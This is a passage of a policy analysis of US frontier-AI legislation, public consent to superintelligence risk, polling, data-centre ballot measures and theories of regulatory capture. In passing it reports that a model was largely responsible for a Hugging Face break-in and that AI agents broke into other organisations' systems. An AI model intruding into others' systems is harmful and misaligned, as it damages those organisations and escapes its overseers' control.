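Under the FRONTIER Act, neither an auditor nor a developer may have a financial interest in the other, and an auditor's fee may not depend on the result. But the developer would still choose the auditor and could hire a more lenient one the next year. For the largest companies, the verifier's licence is a better check. The under secretary must revoke it if models the verifier approved turn out to lack acceptable precautions, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.

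The bill also weakens licensed verifiers' incentive to be careful, by protecting them from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, so a merely careless verifier would be protected too. There is a case for protecting verifiers, since no auditing firm could pay for a trillion-dollar disaster and few would take the work if they were liable for one. Limiting damages instead would keep some of the incentive.

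Congress could also stop developers from choosing who checks them. Economists tried this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where officials randomly assigned pollution auditors to factories, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, and pollution is easier to measure than the risk from an AI model, but a similar fund would fit easily into a system that already licenses verifiers.

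Nat Purser, whose institute campaigns for mandatory audits, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases but still wanted improvements.

### Who would do the work

The under secretary would have 180 days to issue rules for safety frameworks, license applications and changes to models, and to open a confidential channel for incident reports, which members of the public could also use. The office would then have to judge whether each verifier's methods were adequate and advise on emergency orders within days.

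The bill does not say how many people would do this work, and the only money it provides comes from fees that cover the cost of registering developers. Even the EU's AI Office, which already has a safety staff, learned of some incidents from the press. An American office would compete with developers and the verifiers it licenses for the same experts. Without a budget to check the verifiers' conclusions, it would probably have to accept them.

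### Prospects in the new Congress

All the bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists that bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and the Science Committee also has to consider it. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November.

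Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. They can pass a bill through the House without Republican votes, but they need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a presidential veto with every member voting, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

President Trump favours self-policing by the industry, and his administration has opposed even a mild state bill. In February the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader in a letter that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by the Republican Doug Fiefia and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast. The bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, much as California does. It died in the state senate. Trump might still sign a federal bill, especially one that overrode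 state laws. Trahan's revision gives up most of that override, which makes it more attractive to Democrats but gives Trump less reason to sign it.

The revision has also divided its sponsors. Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. If she does, she could lose some of the Republicans she needs for a veto-proof majority. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

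Democrats disagree about who should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, declined to rule out a special House panel on it, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their authority. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who supported a joint committee on AI, lost the contest for party leader to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Schumer has not said whether he wants one. A special panel could combine rules on security, commerce and research in one bill, but setting it up would take time, and the existing committees might still insist on approving their parts.

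Members of both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Moran co-chairs. It has more than two dozen members and plans to help write bills and to inform Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions. Unlike the caucus, committees can compel a company to answer questions, and several incoming Democratic chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. Their investigations can begin in January and do not need the president's signature.

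## Whether the public has been given a say

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and kept under control, and until there was "strong public buy-in". Under these conditions, the public could refuse the technology even if experts agreed that it was safe. The second condition reflects a common complaint that a few companies are imposing a grave risk on people who never agreed to it.

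### The argument from consent

The complaint can be set out as an argument:

1. Companies trying to build superintelligence expose nearly everyone to a risk of grave and irreversible harm.
2. It is wrong to expose people to such a risk unless they have agreed to it or had a fair say in whether to accept it.
3. Most people have neither agreed nor had such a say.
4. The companies are therefore wronging these people, and governments that could stop them are failing to protect the public.

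The argument works even if the risk is low. If a project had a one-in-10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected number of deaths would be 800,000. Someone who considers loss of control impossible can reject the first premise, at least for that danger. Dario Amodei can't easily do so, since he puts the chance of AI's future going very badly at one in four.

The second premise needs more defence, because people impose small risks on one another all the time. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that the right must have exceptions. Anyone who drives endangers pedestrians slightly, and if every pedestrian could forbid it, nobody could drive. Hansson therefore accepts exposing a person to a risk only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving can pass this test, because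 most people both cause and bear the risk, and nearly everyone benefits from the roads. Frontier AI does worse on both counts. A farmer in Kenya imposes no comparable risk on OpenAI's investors, and although she may one day benefit from a medicine discovered with AI, nobody has guaranteed her a share of the gains.

Hansson's test concerns who gains and who bears the risk, while the political philosopher Robert Goodin examined who should get to decide. In a 2007 article, he considered the principle that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Almost any decision might affect almost anyone, so he concluded that the principle, taken seriously, would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. Because this is impractical, he discussed substitutes, such as limiting what a country may do to outsiders or making it compensate them. Compensation would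 be impossible after a disaster that left no survivors.

The second premise is therefore most defensible if it requires only that a body answerable to the people at risk decide how much risk is acceptable and on what terms. It can't require every individual's consent, because that would give each person a veto.

### Replies to the argument

Defenders of the developers can point out that elected governments have the power to stop AI development and have not used it. In a democracy, companies may do what the law doesn't forbid, and voters can replace legislators who get this wrong. This argument is fairly strong for the European Union, where an elected Parliament and the national governments allowed frontier models subject to binding duties. It is weaker for the US Congress, which has neither approved the development of superintelligence nor forbidden it. Because 41 senators can block most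 bills, inaction may continue even when a majority wants a law. The argument barely holds in Britain, where Labour promised voters binding rules and then did not introduce them. Legislators also can't give informed permission for risks they don't know about, and developers keep their most advanced models private.

A second defence is that people consent by using the products. A person who opens a chatbot accepts some risks, such as a wrong answer or loss of privacy, and can avoid them by closing it. But cancelling a subscription doesn't protect anyone from a pandemic that someone else started with a model's help. The model mostly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in had no customers, so nobody could have consented to its risks by using it.

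Users seem to distinguish personal benefit from shared risk. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll of October 2026, 50% of Americans said AI was good for them personally and 57% said it was bad for society, so at least 7% held both views, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) also found worry about AI among people who use it. Using a product is good evidence that people accept the risks to themselves, but almost no evidence that they consent to a risk that falls on everyone.

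Most technologies, including electricity, cars and the internet, spread without a public vote. Requiring one might have let a nervous majority block things that people later valued, which is a good reason not to hold a vote on every new product. But governments do require permission for some activities that could seriously harm bystanders, such as running a nuclear power station, and they have occasionally asked the voters. In 1978 Austria held a referendum on a nuclear power station it had already built at Zwentendorf. Just over half of the voters rejected it, and it never opened. Austria had paid for a plant it couldn't use, so governments would do better to ask early. Past practice also doesn't settle what is right. The United States tested nuclear weapons in the Pacific without asking the islanders exposed to the fallout, and few people would now cite that as a model.

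The hardest objection for supporters of a national vote is that it would exclude people abroad. About 96% of the world's population lives outside the United States, so even a unanimous American vote for superintelligence would leave most of those at risk without a say. But this doesn't justify leaving the decision to company boards, which answer to far fewer people than Congress does. A vote to stop is also easier to justify to foreigners than a vote to continue, because a country that restrains its own companies imposes no new risk on anyone. It may still deny other countries some benefits, or leave the lead to a less careful developer. No international body can currently make the decision for everyone. The UN's scientific panel can only give advice, and the talks between Washington and Beijing involve only two governments.

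A narrower version of the argument holds despite the four replies. If companies are imposing a risk that nobody can opt out of, an accountable public body should decide whether to allow it. This would not require a referendum on every model, though citizens of one country still couldn't consent for the whole world. American law has not yet given any such body the power to decide.

### What people tell pollsters

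Opinion polls give some idea of what people would choose, though they can't authorise anything. The poll most closely linked to the Statement on Superintelligence is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey for the Future of Life Institute. The other main results come from two Reuters/Ipsos polls, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* and Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. The table paraphrases the questions.

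| Poll | Sample and date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 US adults, 29 September to 5 October 2025 | How should superhuman AI be developed? | 64%: never, or only after confirming that it is safe and controllable |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 1,277 US adults, four days to 20 September 2026 | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Same poll | Same sample | Which matters more, safe and responsible development or staying ahead of the world? | 73% safety, 23% staying ahead |
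| Reuters/Ipsos | 3,526 registered US voters, six days to 5 October 2026 | Could AI get out of control and risk the future of humankind? | 62% yes |

The 64% in the 2025 poll combines the 30% of respondents who thought companies should never develop superhuman AI with the roughly 34% who would accept it once it was confirmed to be safe. Another 16% wanted development to follow normal business processes or go as fast as possible. The poll therefore supports the Statement's conditional ban much better than a permanent one.

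The institute used the poll in its campaign for a ban. Hardin (2026) wrote in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that superintelligence "sorely lacks" public buy-in, and cited a new poll as proof. The survey's wording was more balanced than its use in the campaign might suggest. Respondents read that superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", that supporters expected enormous benefits and that critics warned of extreme risks. But they also read that many researchers thought superhuman AI might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Few people think about this prospect in everyday life, so some respondents may have formed their opinions during the survey.

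Some answers were hard to reconcile. The three most popular approaches to advanced AI were regulating it heavily, regulating it like pharmaceuticals and regulating it like software, although software usually needs no approval before release. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) emphasises the 73% who supported slow, heavily regulated development. It doesn't mention that 59% also thought competition with other countries was a good reason to develop superhuman AI. People can want strict rules and still worry about falling behind, but a legislator would have to choose between policies that respondents could support at the same time.

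The opposition doesn't seem to come simply from ignorance. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI could already do, and 72% of high scorers opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of low scorers. People who described themselves as advanced or expert were less concerned, and 46% of them supported unrestricted development. But they were also more likely to work in technology, so their incomes may have influenced their views as much as their knowledge did.

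When asked who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, respondents most often chose international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientists. Developers came fourth. Respondents didn't necessarily want to make the decision themselves, which fits the modest version of the consent argument, that people need a decision-maker they trust and can hold to account. However, scientific organisations are not accountable to voters either.

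Question wording explains several differences between the 2026 polls. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey conducted from 16 to 18 September with 2,051 adults, most respondents thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. That same week, 73% of the Reuters/Ipsos sample ranked safety above staying ahead. A person can hold both views, but Reuters/Ipsos made respondents choose which mattered more. Most CBS respondents wanted to slow AI, and very few wanted to stop it completely.

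A similar difference affects the results on extinction. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62% thought AI *could* put humanity's future at risk, while only 33% in the ABC poll that month called human extinction a *high* risk. Reuters found about the same share in August 2025 as in October, so a year of warnings and break-ins had not noticeably changed this view. All of these polls cover only Americans, so they can't show whether people elsewhere would accept the risk.

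### Votes on data centres

The public's clearest binding decisions about AI have been on data centres. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) cites a wider count by the election encyclopaedia Ballotpedia, in which 46 of the 47 measures decided in 2026 favoured more limits. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* explains that the exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected compulsory public hearings before large industrial projects are approved. Other trackers give slightly different totals.

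Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that more than half of these measures began as citizens' initiatives. In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, organisers needed 212 valid signatures, but officials accepted only 192 of the 301 they submitted. With hours left before the deadline, the organisers collected more and finished with 229. More than 76% of voters then approved a ban on data centres above 25 megawatts, according to Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*.

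The measures ranged from permanent bans to 180-day pauses on construction, and a few only advised officials to act. A Kansas measure, described in The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026), bars for ten years any data centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it. In Sunbury, Ohio, where Amazon had planned a $2 billion data centre, more than 78% of voters banned sites above 25 megawatts. But National Law Review notes that state law often protects projects that already have approval, so a vote can come too late to stop them. It also expects companies with existing data centres to face less competition and perhaps charge higher rents.

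The votes fit the principle that those affected should decide on local effects such as noise, water use and electricity bills. They do little about catastrophic risk, because a company refused permission in one town can build in another, and limiting the size of a building does not limit what a developer may train. At 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its cooling, a 25-megawatt site could run about 17,900 chips. If each chip could perform 10^15 operations a second and ran at 40% efficiency, the site would complete 10^26 operations in 10^26 ÷ (17,900 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 14 million seconds, or a little over five months. A developer could therefore train a model that falls under California's law in a data centre small enough for Upper Sandusky.

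Many such bans across the country could still slow AI development by making computing power scarcer and more expensive. Voters would then have influenced the pace of development without deciding how fast it should go or which safeguards it needed.

### Consultations, assemblies and company experiments

People can give their views on AI more directly through other channels, but the results aren't binding. The White House invited public comments on its 2025 AI action plan and received thousands. American agencies must normally consider significant comments before they issue a binding rule, and they must explain their decision, but they don't have to do what most commenters want. That duty didn't apply to the action plan because it was a statement of policy, not a binding rule.

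A citizens' assembly gives a small group of people, chosen by lot to resemble the population, time to question experts and make recommendations. In early 2024, during its presidency of the EU Council, Belgium held a panel on AI with 60 citizens over three weekends. Their recommendations were advisory. An assembly can have a greater effect if politicians follow it with a binding vote. Ireland did this in 2018, when a referendum on abortion changed the constitution after a citizens' assembly had recommended reform. No country has held such a referendum on frontier AI.

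Developers have run their own experiments with public input. In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for what it called "democratic inputs to AI". The winning teams tested ways for the public to help write rules for AI systems, for example by having people with opposing views deliberate online. OpenAI said at the start that it did not intend the experiments to be binding for the time being. The $1 million total was also small compared with the billions the company was raising.

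Later that year, Anthropic went further and trained a model on the public's answers. Anthropic uses a list of written principles, which it calls a constitution, to train a model's behaviour. The company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on one another's suggestions. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The model trained on it performed about as well as a comparison model on language and mathematics tests and showed less bias in a test of social stereotypes.

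Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights from this exercise to the constitution of Claude 3, so the participants had a small effect on a commercial product. But the company decided who took part, which question to ask and which answers to use. The question was also much narrower than the one raised by the Statement on Superintelligence. Participants could say how a chatbot should behave, but not whether Anthropic should build more powerful models or what risk it could impose on others by doing so. The OpenAI grants had the same limitation. These exercises may improve products for their users, but they barely address the consent argument about shared risk.

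### Whether the November election was a mandate

After the midterms, Lau and colleagues wrote that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate" on AI. The main evidence is an NBC News exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, splits that figure into 23% crucial and 33% major. In the same poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, according to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit.

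CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters. This may not be independent confirmation, because the networks may have drawn on the same interviews. NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026) reports that several news organisations shared one poll of tens of thousands of voters. The sample was large enough to limit random error to 0.6 percentage points either way, but its size doesn't make the question less ambiguous.

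AI looks much less important when voters have to rank their concerns. *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026) reports a survey for Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, that asked 3,000 midterm voters to choose the five issues that mattered most to their vote. They chose the cost of living most often (60%), followed by jobs and the economy (39%) and healthcare (34%). Social Security, corruption and immigration were each chosen by at least 30%. AI was not among these leading issues. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) had found that only 4% of voters put AI first or second, although that was before the Hugging Face break-in and the autumn campaign.

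The questions measured different things, so these results don't contradict each other. A voter can call ten issues major factors but can put only two in first or second place. If every voter considered AI a major factor but ranked it sixth, a question like NBC's would show 100%, while one asking for the top five issues would show zero.

The categories also overlap. Someone angry that a data centre had raised her electricity bill would probably choose "cost of living" from Navigator's list. NBC combined AI with data centres, so the 56% includes an unknown number of people who cared about electricity or water and hardly thought about dangerous models. The result is good evidence that the subject mattered to many voters, but not that it decided how they voted.

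Party loyalty supports the same conclusion. Most Republicans interviewed for CBS opposed a new data centre in their area, but they still predominantly voted Republican. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* quotes Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute as saying that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump. Navigator's results suggest otherwise. When it asked voters to say in their own words what message they wanted to send, 27% called for change and 24% gave an answer directed against Trump.

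An election gives a mandate for a policy when candidates propose it clearly and enough people vote for them because of it. By that standard, the local votes on data centres gave about as clear a mandate as possible, since each ballot contained the actual proposal. Democrats who supported a moratorium on data centres also won the governorships of Texas and Georgia, though their campaigns covered many other subjects. The mandate for federal regulation of frontier AI is weaker, because few voters could choose between candidates with detailed positions on audits, emergency orders or licences. A new law would still have broad support, since 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans told Reuters/Ipsos in October that they supported stricter regulation.

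There were exceptions. According to Crowell & Moring, William Lawrence won a House seat in Michigan after centring his campaign on a local data centre and calling for a pause in AI development. He can reasonably claim a mandate from his district, but the country as a whole did not vote on a pause, and most people in the September CBS poll did not want to stop AI altogether. Congress can fairly say that the public wants stricter AI regulation, but it can't cite the election as approval for the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft or a ban on superintelligence.

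Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and protect electricity customers from costs linked to data centres. Senators had introduced the bill in September, so the election didn't produce it, but it deals with the part of AI policy on which voters had been clearest.

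## Why governments accepted the developers' arguments

Most Americans want stricter regulation of AI, yet by early December 2026 Congress had passed no law on frontier AI safety. Britain had postponed its frontier AI bill, and California's governor had vetoed the strictest bill his legislature passed. These outcomes suited most developers, and there are five plausible explanations for them. Each predicts that developers will win under different conditions.

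### Five explanations and their predictions

The theory of capture starts from the time and effort a voter needs to learn about a policy. Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), used the example of import quotas that raised Americans' spending on oil products by at least $5 billion a year. The quotas cost each of the country's roughly 205 million people about $24, too little to be worth investigating. The oil industry had far more at stake and could offer a political party the votes and money it needed. A politician who refused ten such industries would face a campaign by each to replace him, and he could not build a majority from people whom a single policy had made only slightly worse off.

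Capture theory also predicts when an industry will lose. Stigler found that states had licensed fewer of the occupations whose members mostly work for businesses, which have a reason to resist higher pay for licensed workers. By the same reasoning, developers should beat a scattered public but struggle against other organised groups, such as record companies or state officials.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in a 1982 article that business can constrain governments without lobbying them. *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly, 2007) summarises the argument. A government cannot order companies to invest or hire, so it has to induce them. Doubling the minimum wage overnight, for example, would probably cause unemployment and an outflow of capital. Politicians foresee this and never propose the policy, so companies don't have to campaign against it. Blokland, in *Politics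 is no Match for Business*, sees the same dependence in the dealings between Elon Musk and the social democratic government of Brandenburg, where Tesla built a factory. On this view, parties of both left and right can be expected to soften rules when growth depends on investors who can go elsewhere. The pressure should be weaker when a rule covers sales, because a developer that moves its data centre abroad still has to obey European law to sell in Europe.

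Officials may also depend on developers for knowledge, access to unreleased models, and advice from people who know how to test them. Dickinson cites research arguing that agencies without enough expertise in a new technology have to turn to the industry for guidance. Technical information seems to matter to regulators. Tran and colleagues describe a survey of 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who valued public comments that contained data and technical recommendations. If dependence on developers for information explains AI policy, we would expect rules to copy what developers already do, and governments with their own experts to be more independent.

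Another theory, from Culpepper (2012) in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience means how much the public cares about an issue. He studied rules on corporate control, including hostile takeovers, in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, a subject few voters follow. For AI, the theory predicts that developers will do best in committee amendments and technical guidance, and worst on questions that voters can understand from a single sentence. It also suggests that an expensive campaign can backfire by drawing attention to the issue. According to *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business*, the introduction to a set of articles on Culpepper's work, a subject's salience is not fixed, and either campaigners or a break-in can create it.

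The simplest explanation is that officials heard the developers' arguments and agreed with them. If so, they should give the same reasons in private as in public, accept good arguments and reject bad ones, and change their minds when the evidence changes. But persuasion is hard to separate from the other explanations, because an official who learned most of what she knows about AI from developers may sincerely share their views.

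### What it takes to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, say that critics diagnose capture far too easily. They define it as a process that repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry's interest, through the industry's own intent and action. Someone who alleges capture should therefore

1. define the public interest in a way that others could show to be mistaken;
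2. show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
3. show that the industry intended the move and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

A motive alone proves little. If a son argued bitterly with his father days before the father was murdered, the police would want to question him, but no court should convict him on that evidence. Carpenter and Moss also discuss an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that regulated railways, because the regulator could be "of great use to the railroads". The letter shows only what Olney expected to happen, though scholars have often quoted it as proof of capture. The best American example of capture may be the Civil Aeronautics Board, which by Stigler's account had not let any new major airline start since the board's creation in 1938.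 Even in that case, Carpenter and Moss find it hard to prove that airlines caused the policy.

Most claims about AI meet only part of this standard. Records of lobbying and donations show what developers wanted and what they did to get it, but not whether their efforts changed policy. A law that suits developers shows that they benefited, but officials might have written the same law without their influence. People also disagree about what is in the public interest. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases and rarely cause serious harm will regard light regulation as good policy.

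In ProMarket, an online publication on competition and regulation, Carpenter suggests settling that disagreement by defining the public interest according to the statutes that elected legislators have passed. Researchers could use this method to judge whether the European Commission enforces the AI Act as written. It is much less useful for American federal policy on frontier safety, because Congress has passed no statute on the subject to compare officials' actions with.

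California's SB 53 comes closest to meeting all three requirements, because the legislature's analysts linked the weaker text to opponents' concerns. It is harder to show that the changes left the public worse off. Critics can point to the audits that legislators dropped, but opponents can reply that nobody yet knew how to audit a frontier model well. The analysis also doesn't show that frontier developers in particular obtained the changes. One bill doesn't establish a repeated pattern, although New York made similar concessions.

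If this was capture, it was what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, in which an industry reduces a rule's benefits but still leaves the public better off than with no rule. In strong capture, the public would be better off if the rule were abolished or completely replaced. Under SB 53, developers can no longer ignore their safety frameworks without risking a fine, so a critic of the concessions has more reason to strengthen the law than to repeal it.

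### Weakened rules and protected incumbents

Stigler expected industries to seek rules that keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture", in which an industry gets rules weakened or removed. In one plausible example from the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies stopped states from applying their mortgage laws to the banks those agencies supervised. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has proposed a statement that federal regulation already overrides parts of state AI laws, which is similar in form to the banking agencies' action. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation is less likely to be capture when elected politicians approve it openly than when an agency brings it about. By that reasoning, the FTC's proposal deserves more suspicion than the moratorium on state laws that Congress debated and rejected.

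The opposite worry is that safety rules help incumbents. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's view that a rule can improve health or safety and still reduce competition. Large drug companies can more easily afford to prove that a medicine works than small ones can, and the American banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the market. Economists use the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" for an alliance between people who want a rule on moral grounds and people who profit from it, because smugglers and preachers both gained from bans on alcohol. Anthropic and the campaign groups that supported SB 53 could be such an alliance.

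The record on frontier AI gives limited support to the worry about regulatory capture. OpenAI, Google and Meta all objected to SB 1047, which would be strange if they had expected it to protect them. The state laws that passed also exempt smaller companies from most duties. Stigler noticed that politics often favours small firms. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. Companies that warn about capture may also be as self-interested as those that ask for rules, since the warning is a convenient argument for a business that wants no rules.

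### Seven decisions compared

The table rates how well each explanation fits six cases, with separate rows for the EU's two decisions. "Fits" means the outcome is roughly what the explanation predicts, and "against" means it is not. "Mixed" means some facts support the explanation and others count against it, and "unclear" means there is too little evidence to judge. The ratings are judgements, and several are close.

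| Decision | Capture | Need for investment | Need for information | Low public attention | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 veto, 2024 | Fits | Fits | Mixed | Against | Mixed |
| EU enacts the AI Act, 2024 | Against | Against | Mixed | Fits | Mixed |
| Britain postpones its frontier bill, 2025 to 2026 | Unclear | Fits | Mixed | Fits | Mixed |
| Senate rejects the moratorium 99 to 1, 2025 | Mixed | Against | Unclear | Fits | Mixed |
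| State disclosure and audit laws, 2025 to 2026 | Mixed | Against | Fits | Fits | Mixed |
| EU delays its high-risk rules, 2026 | Mixed | Fits | Unclear | Unclear | Fits |
| White House accord, 2026 | Mixed | Fits | Unclear | Against | Mixed |

An outcome is weak evidence for one explanation when others also made it likely. Suppose the veto of SB 1047 was 80% likely if lobbying decided the matter, and 60% likely if Governor Newsom weighed the arguments honestly. Someone who started with even odds should then favour lobbying by only 4 to 3. Newsom had heard from developers and investors who wanted a veto. He also noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which is consistent with the explanation that the state's dependence on investment influenced him. But he gave reasons, and he rejected two of the opponents' arguments, as a persuaded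 official might. A year later he signed SB 53, which had the same compute threshold he had criticised, and this makes persuasion a somewhat less convincing explanation.

Some decisions count against the explanation that governments feared losing investment. The EU adopted binding duties despite Altman's warning that OpenAI might leave Europe and despite objections from France, Germany and Italy. California had more AI investment to lose than other states, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based there, yet it passed a frontier law before New York or Illinois. It may have done so because its market is too large for a developer to abandon. The state laws fit much better with the explanation that governments depend on developers for information, because they turned the safety frameworks that several developers already published into a legal duty.

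Stigler's version of capture theory can explain part of the Senate vote, even though the largest technology companies supported the moratorium and lost. State attorneys general and governors were defending their own powers, and the senator whose amendment removed the moratorium came from a state with a law protecting its musicians. These opponents were much better organised than the general public. The vote also fits Culpepper's theory, since supporters of preemption lost in an open fight and then turned to agencies and courts, which fewer voters follow.

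Dependence on investment is the explanation with the most direct support in Britain, where a newspaper reported that ministers feared making the country less attractive to AI companies. Dependence on information is harder to apply, because the AI Security Institute gives ministers more expertise of their own than most governments have, and they still didn't introduce the bill. However, the institute needs developers' consent to test models, so ministers may have feared losing that access if they passed a law. But a law that required testing would have removed the need for consent.

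The White House accord is the hardest case for the theory of low attention to explain. It followed two months of news about AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems, and polls showed that the public cared more about safety than about staying ahead. The administration still chose self-policing. Culpepper could reply that the attention led to the accord and that there might otherwise have been no commitments at all, or that few voters ranked AI among their main concerns. These replies would make the theory very hard to disprove unless researchers decide in advance how much attention is enough. Ten years after his book, Culpepper judged that quiet politics was "alive and well", though he also examined how populist politics challenges business.

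Persuasion gets the most "mixed" ratings because officials almost always give reasons for their decisions, whatever their actual motives. The strongest evidence for persuasion is the EU's delay. The technical standards that companies needed were late, and the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules that depended on them. The European Parliament and the Council adopted the delay but left in place the frontier duties that Mistral and others had also wanted to pause. This is consistent with legislators accepting the stronger argument and rejecting the weaker one.

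None of the five explanations fits all seven decisions. Low public attention does best overall because it accounts for some of the developers' defeats as well as their successes. But the cases are few, and people may have remembered them because of how they ended. A fairer test would include bills that died unnoticed in committee.

### Two assumptions in the question

Governments only partly accepted the developers' arguments. The EU imposed binding duties, Illinois required audits and 99 senators voted to remove the moratorium. Developers also didn't all make the same arguments. Musk, who owned one of the developers, supported SB 1047, while OpenAI opposed it, and Newsom's veto of the bill disappointed Musk but pleased several other developers. Meta refused to sign a European code that OpenAI accepted. By September 2026 OpenAI was calling for mandatory national rules, and 20 days later the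 administration settled for voluntary ones, which were closer to OpenAI's 2025 position than to its current one.

A government can also have its own reasons for doing what developers want. Trump made American dominance in AI national policy before the companies submitted their proposals for his action plan. Britain may have held back its bill to stay close to Washington. In both cases a government was responding to another government, which none of the five explanations covers directly.

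Inaction may not need a special explanation. Carpenter and Moss point out that the filibuster, the need for both chambers to agree and the presidential veto make American policy hard to change, even when no industry has captured it. The lack of a federal frontier AI law is therefore weak evidence of whether most members of Congress found the developers convincing.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

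Dated drafts and meeting records would be the best evidence of capture. A researcher would look for wording from a company's paper that entered a bill soon after a meeting, and would check whether groups without money made similar requests and failed. The documents that *Time* obtained on OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels do not show all of this.

Dependence on investment should leave different evidence. A ministry might advise against a rule because it expected companies to build elsewhere, even though none had threatened to. A concession that no company had requested would be especially strong evidence, since lobbying could not explain it. If persuasion was decisive, officials' private notes, ideally written before the lobbying began, should contain the same reasons as their speeches. To test dependence on information, researchers could study whether a government's position changed after it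 hired its own testers or lost access to models, as Britain lost access to one Anthropic model in September 2026.

The low-attention theory is the easiest to test with numbers, because the Hugging Face break-in made AI safety more prominent within days. Suppose legislators accepted 60% of the changes developers requested before July 2026 and 30% of those requested afterwards. Some of that fall might reflect a general turn against technology companies. If the acceptance rate for the industry's requests on an unrelated subject, such as online advertising, fell from 55% to 50% over the same period, the fall linked to AI would be 30 − 5 = 25 percentage points. Researchers would also need to check that developers had not started asking for more.

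Much of this evidence is hard to obtain. The American Freedom of Information Act does not apply to Congress, and British departments can withhold papers about how they formed a policy if they judge that secrecy serves the public better. But companies hold copies of what they sent to officials. The House committees that plan to investigate AI companies in 2027 could demand those records, along with the companies' own assessments of which requests succeeded.
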